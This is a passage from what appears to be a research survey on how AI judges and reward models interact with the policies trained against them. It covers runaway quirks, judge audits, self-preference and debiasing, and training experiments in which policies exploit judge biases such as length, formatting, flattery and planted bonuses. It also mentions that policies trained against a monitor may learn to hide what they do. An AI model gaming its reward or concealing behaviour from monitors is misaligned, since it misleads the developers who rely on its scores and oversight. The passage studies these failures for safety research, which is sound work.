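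The outcome then depends on whether the model settles on answers to individual problems before the shared quirk takes over. Each problem-specific part receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared part receives the signal from every problem. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle each one, so the shared quirk has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the model starts giving the same answer to everything when $\lambda^2 N G$ exceeds about 2.6, where $G$ is larger for less confident models. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, $G$ is about 0.51, which gives a threshold near 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations.

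Unlike the constant $k$, the coupling here helps the quirk only while the model is undecided, so a runaway can begin and then stop before it changes any answers. In this simplified model, collapse never occurs if training starts outside the undecided range on every problem. Collapse is also impossible at any $N$ if growing confident on one problem makes the model sufficiently more confident in the answer it already prefers on each of the others. Ding found that a small Transformer collapsed more easily than the simplified model.

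### What the guarantees for self-rewarding guarantee

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a model whose reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response. They prove that repeated training on this reward is stable, which seems to contradict the worry about runaway.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what one round does. If $\eta$ is the strength of the training pressure, then

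$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\, e^{\eta \log \pi_t} = \pi_t^{\,1+\eta}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the log-odds between any two responses by $1 + \eta$. If a prompt has two responses, a flattering one at 60% and a plain one at 40%, and $\eta = 0.5$, the flattering response rises to 65%, 71%, 80%, 89% and 96% over five rounds. A fixed judge would add the same amount to the log-odds each round, but here the amount grows by half each time. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so a flattering response that started at 40% would disappear. The reward goes to individual responses, so a quirk spread over many rare wordings can lose even if it is common overall.

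Fu and colleagues assume the following:

- Training can represent the best model under the penalised objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favourite response a probability of at least $m$.
- The favourite always leads the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$.
- The KL penalty is weak, with a price in the training loss of at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of response pairs per round.

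Under these assumptions, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nm})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability the starting model gives its favourite. The second term shrinks as $T$ grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

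The "favourite" is the model's own most probable response, whether or not it is good. A model that flatters with near certainty on every prompt satisfies the guarantee. The exact update never changes which response is the favourite, so it removes the starting model's uncertainty and keeps its preferences. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) similarly concludes that rewards a model generates for itself help if its confidence tracks correctness and reinforce its errors if not.

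The claim about poor starting models is also weaker than it looks. The minimum $m$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/m$, and the fading term is never larger than the constant one. A very uncertain starting model makes $m$ small, so the bound stays loose no matter how many rounds follow.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data on which developers later retrain them, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the standard condition for retraining to reach a stable model, $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the data move when the model changes, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the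 training loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds data that the model can't affect. If such data always make up at least half of the total, the condition allows $\varepsilon$ to be twice as large.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply this theory to reward models, where the data are the responses of a policy trained against the current reward model. They point out that the condition for stability generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the loop may still be stable when the condition fails.

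Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. In a simplified notation, each retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

where $s$ is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, $b$ is the strength of feedback, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. This converges to $s/(1+\delta-b)$ if $|b| < 1 + \delta$. Feedback below the threshold can still exaggerate a lot. With no penalty and $b = 0.9$, the result is ten times the original signal.

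Hardt also proves that if developers rescale the model after each round, the model converges to the direction of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback. But this result assumes equal feedback in every direction, whereas a runaway quirk would have unusually strong feedback. Suppose quality has a stable signal of 1 and no feedback, while a quirk has no stable signal and a feedback of 2. A small quirk then roughly doubles each round and ends up outweighing quality by 1.7 to 1. Hardt's more general theorem excludes this case by limiting feedback in the other directions.

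For language models, Hardt mixes fresh data with the latest model's own text. With 10% fresh data, the error shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers also keep all the old data, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. With no fresh data the model doesn't change, so copying its own text doesn't amplify a quirk in this idealised setting unless a judge selects which text to keep.

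*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of gradual retraining methods reaches stability no matter how strongly the model affects its data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. A model that flatters and a judge that rewards flattery could likewise be stable together.

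### When retraining should produce resistance

In chase-away selection, females evolve resistance to the ornament because responding to it leaves them with fewer offspring. Prediction error plays the same role for a reward model. If people who dislike padding supply the labels, a judge that scores padded answers highly will predict those labels poorly, and retraining will correct it. The judge's weight on padding then falls as padding spreads, so $k$ is negative. Self-rewarding has no such error, because there are no outside labels to compare with the model's scores.

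In the two-variable model, a negative $k$ rules out a runaway, and with any outside anchor the system returns to neutral. Escalation also requires that the judge still reward a stronger or better disguised version of the trait. For example, a judge that has learned to ignore one needless citation might still reward ten, and a judge that discounts ten might reward invented page numbers.

*Cooper* (2025) is an example of the hopeful case, in which updating the reward model alongside the policy closed exploits that a static reward model left open. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey methods that go further by training the judge against the policy's exploits. They also warn that a judge and a policy without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts, and that policies trained against a monitor may learn to hide what they are doing.

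The rule for accepting updates matters too. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, study agents that train together with a bank of written skills. If developers keep the skills that best suit the current policy, the skills and policy become specialised to each other, and rewriting the skills tends to hurt performance. In their theory, reversing the rule reduces this fragility. By analogy, developers who keep whichever judge best agrees with the current policy would themselves add to the coupling between judge and policy.

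### Conditions to look for

Runaway is more likely if:

- Successive judges, tested on the same pairs of responses that differ only in the quirk, prefer it more strongly each time. In antagonistic coevolution this preference would fall while the quirk grew.
- The judge shares the policy's weights, or gives higher scores to responses that the policy finds probable.
- The judge or the policy supplies the labels for the judge's retraining.
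- Developers train the policy for a long time between batches of fresh labels.
- Developers reset the KL reference to the newest model each round, and nothing else in training penalises the quirk.
- The starting model is undecided on many prompts, and one quirk can affect its answers to all of them.

It is less likely if:

- A steady share of labels comes from people or programs whose verdicts don't shift with the model's outputs.
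- Those labels cover pairs in which only one response has the quirk.
- Models from different families judge each other, as in *Co-RL* (2026), and don't share the quirk.
- The judge gives little extra reward for doubling an already strong quirk.
- The log-odds of the quirk rise by less in each round. Hardt shows that three successive versions of a model are enough to estimate the feedback, if its strength is constant. A second change smaller than the first means that the loop is settling.

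## Audits of reward models and AI judges

The features a judge scores highly partly determine whether a policy trained on its scores picks up a quirk or exaggerates it. Researchers can identify these features without training a policy, usually by giving the judge two responses that differ in one feature and recording which one it scores higher.

### Where judges and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to contain more of that feature. Rewriting also changes other things, such as word choice, so they had the model rewrite the new answer again without the feature and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice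 was used.

The four reward models in the study, all trained on the public Skywork preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. They strongly preferred lists, but people did too, so they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Three commercial AI models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

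The 39.4% figure overstates the bias. Two judges who each choose answers at random will disagree on half the pairs, though neither is biased. A better measure is the difference between how often models and people choose the version with the feature. This difference averaged 20.5 percentage points for the reward models.

To see where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data, but they don't estimate how much of the bias the imbalances explain.

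Counting wins may cause some of the exaggeration. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. But if a judge adds 0.18 to every answer with jargon, the answer with jargon will win every pair that is otherwise equal, because the higher score always wins. Win rates are therefore a better guide to best-of-N selection than to training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap matters.

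### Quirks that persist and quirks that reverse

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited four recent reward models and one older one, mostly on questions with known answers. They also tried to remove each quirk with a simple correction to the models' internal activity.

| Quirk | Test | Result | Does the correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Expand correct maths answers from about 171 words to 477 | The older model favours the long version; several newer ones penalise it | Yes |
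| Dislike of hedging | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Position | Move the correct option among A, B, C and D | Results vary by 2 to 28% | For three of the five models |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Judges side with the user 24 to 63% of the time | No |
| Style of particular models | Correlate scores with how typical a response is of each model | About 0.1 on average, up to 0.4 | Fein and colleagues class it as resistant |

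The length result shows that a quirk can change direction between generations of judges. Developers curated the newer judges' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these judges now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

For the style test, Fein and colleagues counted a response as typical of a language model if that model assigned it a higher probability than a panel of other models did. They scored 4,800 responses this way for ten language models. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how a judge ranks responses, compared with 16% for a correlation of 0.4.

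These audits can find only the quirks that researchers think to test. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a fairly typical list, which adds emoji and exclamation marks to the features above. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and tested them by changing the responses. It found preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed as a number. The second preference is surprising given the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found, and suggests that the wording of a doubt can affect a judge's score more than the doubt itself.

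### Preferences from before the judge existed

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may keep preferences the language model had before any training on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading public reward models, each built on a language model from either Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family.

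They gave the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of 263 words that experts had sorted into agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

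Llama-based judges ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based judges did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. However, even the Llama-based judges had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based judges had five communion words and no agency words.

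#### Tracing the preference to the base model

Christian and colleagues next measured the probabilities that two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to the same words as answers. They found the same split in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those with only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty can be solved for the reward, so for any two models there is a reward that would turn one into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, that reward is proportional to $\log q - \log p$, plus a constant. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have huge log ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

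$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

For example, a word that Gemma gives a probability of 40% and Llama gives 10% scores −0.35. A junk token that Gemma gives a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives one in a million has a much larger log ratio but scores only 0.0000035.

For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

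#### The same preference data, different judges

The ten public reward models might have differed because their developers used different preference data. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

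They repeated this with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. More data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a judge built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both others. Two public reward models by other developers, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, differed strikingly even after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's preferences.

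#### How close this is to a pre-existing bias

This is the closest known parallel to a pre-existing bias in mate choice. The network acquired the preference while learning to predict text, before it was trained as a judge, much as a fish might acquire an attraction to orange from feeding. The evidence that the preference came first is stronger than in the fish, because Christian and colleagues could directly test the model from which the judge was trained. The preference persisted when the training data were identical, which shows that the human comparisons did not fully determine the judges' preferences.

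Female platyfish preferred swords that their own males lacked. But a language model's probabilities describe what it tends to write and partly predict what a judge built from it will reward, so a Llama policy trained against a Llama-based judge may start out with the same leaning as its judge. This resembles Fisher's correlation between ornament and preference more than a sensory bias, although a shared starting point does not produce runaway selection by itself.

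It is also debatable whether preferring "freedom" over "love" is a quirk, since the question has no right answer. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results for answers of several tokens, but judges normally score whole paragraphs, where a preference for particular words may matter much less.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge that rewards text to which it assigns high probability should favour its own responses. But a strong model's preference for its own answers can also be justified, because they are often right.

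*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations using mathematics, factual questions and code. Eleven AI judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, the strongest judges' votes for themselves were correct 95 to 97% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

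Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, it may not be favouring itself, because it may fail to recognise the solution to a problem it couldn't solve. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and having the judge compare it with the same better answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

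Some judges still clearly favored their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being better, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. That result comes from only 20 problems, but the difference was almost as large on 50 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B did not favor its own wrong answers on either set.

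AI judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on single requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. But 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, and the ratio implies that it wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failing code. On medical conversations, which had more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted a model's score by up to 10 points, though several judges graded their own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

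#### Preference for related models

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. They collected 9,312 judgments from judges in four families, and no judge evaluated its own text. Each comparison split one point between two responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses an average of 0.620 points, while judges from other families gave the same responses 0.544, so Qwen's family preference was 7.6 percentage points.

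Measured correctly, all four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Adding blind human ratings of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Simply comparing the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen with its scores for other families would have overstated its preference at 16 points, mostly because Qwen's responses were the best. The same comparison would have hidden the Yi judge's preference, because Yi's responses were the weakest.

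Judges assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this familiarity, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this is not the share of the effect caused by familiarity, since good writing might also be easier to predict. The effect of familiarity was modest. If a judge were otherwise equally likely to choose either of two texts, a one-standard-deviation advantage in familiarity would raise the chance of choosing the more familiar one to about 54%.

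The judges also changed 55.4% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which probably hid some of the family preference.

Other studies find more variation between model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its own successors, which were trained with much of the same procedure.

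Judges' scores can also depend on who they are told made the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference on a task with no right answer when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Developers can prevent this form of favouritism by hiding the author, but this wouldn't remove a preference for familiar text.

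#### Self-preference as a source of coupling

If developers rebuild the judge from each new policy, a bias toward familiar text could make the coupling $k$ positive. As training made a quirk more common, the quirk would be more familiar to each new judge, which would reward it more.

The evidence on familiarity makes this plausible, but none of these studies followed a judge through successive rebuilds, so they don't measure $k$. The modest effect of familiarity suggests that $k$ may often be too small for a runaway.

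### How far developers can remove quirks

Fein and colleagues tried a simple correction. They ran a reward model on examples with and without a feature, such as long and short answers, and subtracted one group's average internal activity from the other's. The difference is a direction in the network's internal space that roughly represents the feature. They then removed each response's component along that direction before the network computed its score. After the length correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed when the feature was agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm.

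Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models with extra comparisons in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted feature. This cut the average difference from people's preferences from 20.5 points to 10.0. Conflicts with the human majority fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not overvalued before retraining.

#### Reweighting the training data

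In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet therefore tried to fix the data without collecting more. They gave each of about 74,500 Skywork pairs a weight and retrained a Gemma 2 9B judge on the weighted data.

To choose the weights, they used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in a short style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with formatting. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. The procedure has four steps:

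1. Train a judge on the original data, then sample many slightly altered copies of it.
2. Measure whether the copies that fit a given training pair better also make smaller errors on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
3. Use these covariances to find weights that should increase errors on Easy comparisons and reduce them on Hard ones.
4. Retrain the judge with those weights. A negative weight, which about 5% of pairs received, means swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

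For a benchmark loss $\phi$ (a measure of error), a pair's influence is

$$\chi_j = -\text{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell_j - L)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $L$ is the average loss over the training data. A negative $\chi_j$ means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark loss. The reasoning is the same as in the covariance theorem, but the population consists of copies of the judge instead of responses.

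| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, before | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| All subjects, after | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Chat, before | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat, after | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Code, before | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Code, after | 73.2 | 52.9 | 29.4 |

A judge that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds of comparison. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17 overall and vanished for chat, but it didn't change for code. Overall accuracy stayed about the same (66.4% compared with 66.9%), so the judge relied less on style without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

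As a side effect, accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The procedure had given less weight to training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal, apparently because the preferred answer in those pairs was also longer. Setting a separate target for each subject raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

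The main result is also somewhat circular, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the correction and to test it. Still, the weights they computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also worked for Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model. This suggests that much of the style bias comes from the data. But judges trained on the same data differed in their preference for agency or communion words.

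#### Using several judges

Developers can also have one judge check another. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues, such as false appeals to authority, to factual questions. When a second Qwen model checked the first, accuracy under the authority cue rose from 66.5% to 74.0%, but GPT-4o was a better checker on three of the four kinds of cue. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

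Taking a vote among several AI judges can't cancel a preference they all share. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), all nine AI judges rewarded cover letters that closely resembled the job advertisement and penalised letters with more paragraphs. Rewarding the resemblance may be partly reasonable, but penalising extra paragraphs looks like a shared quirk.

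### From the judge to the trained model

None of these audits can show that a quirk will reach a trained model, and Fein and colleagues say they didn't test this. A judge's penalty for hedging, for example, has little effect on a policy that almost never hedges.

The opposite error is also possible. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes four reward models that, in a direct test, tended to give lower scores to responses containing the word "AI". When choosing among one policy's responses, however, the same reward models gave higher average scores to those containing "AI", because those responses were better in other ways.

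## Training experiments with a fixed judge

To test whether a judge's quirk reaches the trained model, researchers train a policy against the judge, or use the judge to select outputs, and compare the outputs before and after. The judge stays fixed during each experiment below, so changes in the judge cannot explain any growth in a quirk.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on web questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

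The reward also rose, so the longer answers might have been better. To check, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band before and after training. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total reward gain on web questions and 27% in conversations. It made up 53% on technical questions, but those answers were already near the length limit when training began.

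Another experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length. On web questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Any preference the simulated raters had for length can't fully explain this result, because the length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Training for length apparently improved something else too, perhaps because the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition.

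The reward model was the main source of the problem. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the web comparisons by length, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is close to chance, so the model had apparently learned little besides length.

Not all newer judges share this quirk, and the audits found that some penalise length. To measure how changing the judge affects the policy, *BiasReducer* edited quirks out of a reward model and trained two small policies against the edited and original versions. The policies trained against the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, with no loss of quality.

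Answers can also grow longer without an evaluator quirk. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a small model trained on mathematics lengthened its answers from an average of 837 tokens to 1,049 when the judge was a program that compared final answers with the answer key. The program did not score length, so the extra reasoning was probably useful.

### Lists, bold type and emoji

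Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting quirks from the training data to the policy. For each format, they removed every comparison that contained it from a preference dataset, then added a few hundred in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. Without the additions, the reward model chose the bold version in 57.5% of otherwise identical pairs. When the additions made up 0.7% of the data, it chose the bold version 88% of the time. The same proportion of list comparisons raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

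Zhang and colleagues then trained policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy writes several answers, the judge picks the best and the worst, and training makes the best one more probable relative to the worst. The starting model already used bold type and lists heavily, and training increased both. This happened even when the judge was the reward model whose training data contained no formatting, possibly because of a bias from pretraining or because formatting accompanied something else the judge rewarded.

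The effect was larger when the policy kept producing new answers for the judge. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on answers to 60,000 prompts, all collected from the starting model, and another in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, each using answers from the latest policy. After one round, the second model used about as much formatting as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and later rounds added more. They also reset the KL reference every round, which is when the algebra predicts continued growth with an unchanging judge.

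The training experiments covered only bold type and lists, but the paper's audit also tested emoji. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji in about 87% of otherwise identical pairs, while human preference data showed no such tendency. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore introduce a quirk that the human raters didn't have.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring the quality of thousands of answers usually means paying people to rate them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled comparisons between answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both that model and the gold model. "Quality" here means the gold model's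 score, including any quirks the gold model has.

Both scores rose at first. The smaller model's score then kept rising while the gold score fell, which is overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the judge's errors cancel it. Both depend on the judge and on the method of optimisation. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, quality peaks at an $N$ of about 150, and the gain disappears at an $N$ of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for $N$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

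Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher quality. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at about the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve quality at any given distance.

Random errors in the judge don't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of every gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. A fall requires another kind of error, such as rewarding extra length even after it stops improving quality.

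Later work has extended these laws in several ways:

- **Methods without a separate reward model.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only feature being exploited.
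- **The amount of preference data.** *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves, in a simplified model, that the gain in quality is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$. Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't be expected to help. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.
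- **AI judges.** *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against fixed 4-billion-parameter judges. The training curves show early gains and late reversals, which reports that give only each run's best checkpoint would hide.

### Planting one quirk at a time

Real judges have many quirks at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted quirks one at a time. An AI judge scored each answer against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the total score.

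The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the quirk. They dated the onset to the step when the scores with and without the bonus had clearly diverged and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They also used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio comparing the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a bad one does.

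| Planted quirk | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
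| A set format | Health questions | | None seen |
| Blessing phrases | Following instructions | | None seen |

Features that rarely accompanied good answers took longer to spread. The covariance theorem predicts this, because a feature's frequency changes with the total reward of the answers that carry it, including the part unrelated to the quirk. But there were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common each feature was initially. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two missing cases involved features too rare for the policy to find during training.

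After the onset, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the set format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The bonus was constant, so the rapid increases in the other five runs are not evidence of runaway.

Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected how fast the format spread. This may be partly because the training method, GRPO, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which cancels some of the difference in bonus size.

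The quirks also lowered quality. Training raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted quirk, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

A judge's quirk can also have only a weak effect on the policy. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) trained reward models to prefer a certain kind of response when a trigger document was present. The preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 on two datasets, but the effects in the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper attributes this drop to the KL penalty. The covariance theorem implies that the ratio between the preference and the effect will vary with the training pressure and the starting model.

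Wang and colleagues kept the bonus throughout training, so their runs don't show whether a quirk would persist after its removal. The algebra implies that further training without the bonus should reduce the quirk if the KL reference is still the original model, but not necessarily if developers have made the quirky model the new reference.

### A judge whose scores stayed close to the truth

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges without special training for the task are easy to exploit when they grade mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did much better. It is a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They then froze it and trained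 a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps.

The comparison judge used the same underlying model and calibration procedure, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions. During each training run, the researchers checked 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key, which neither judge could see.

| | Judge with added output layer | Comparison judge |
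|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on new problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

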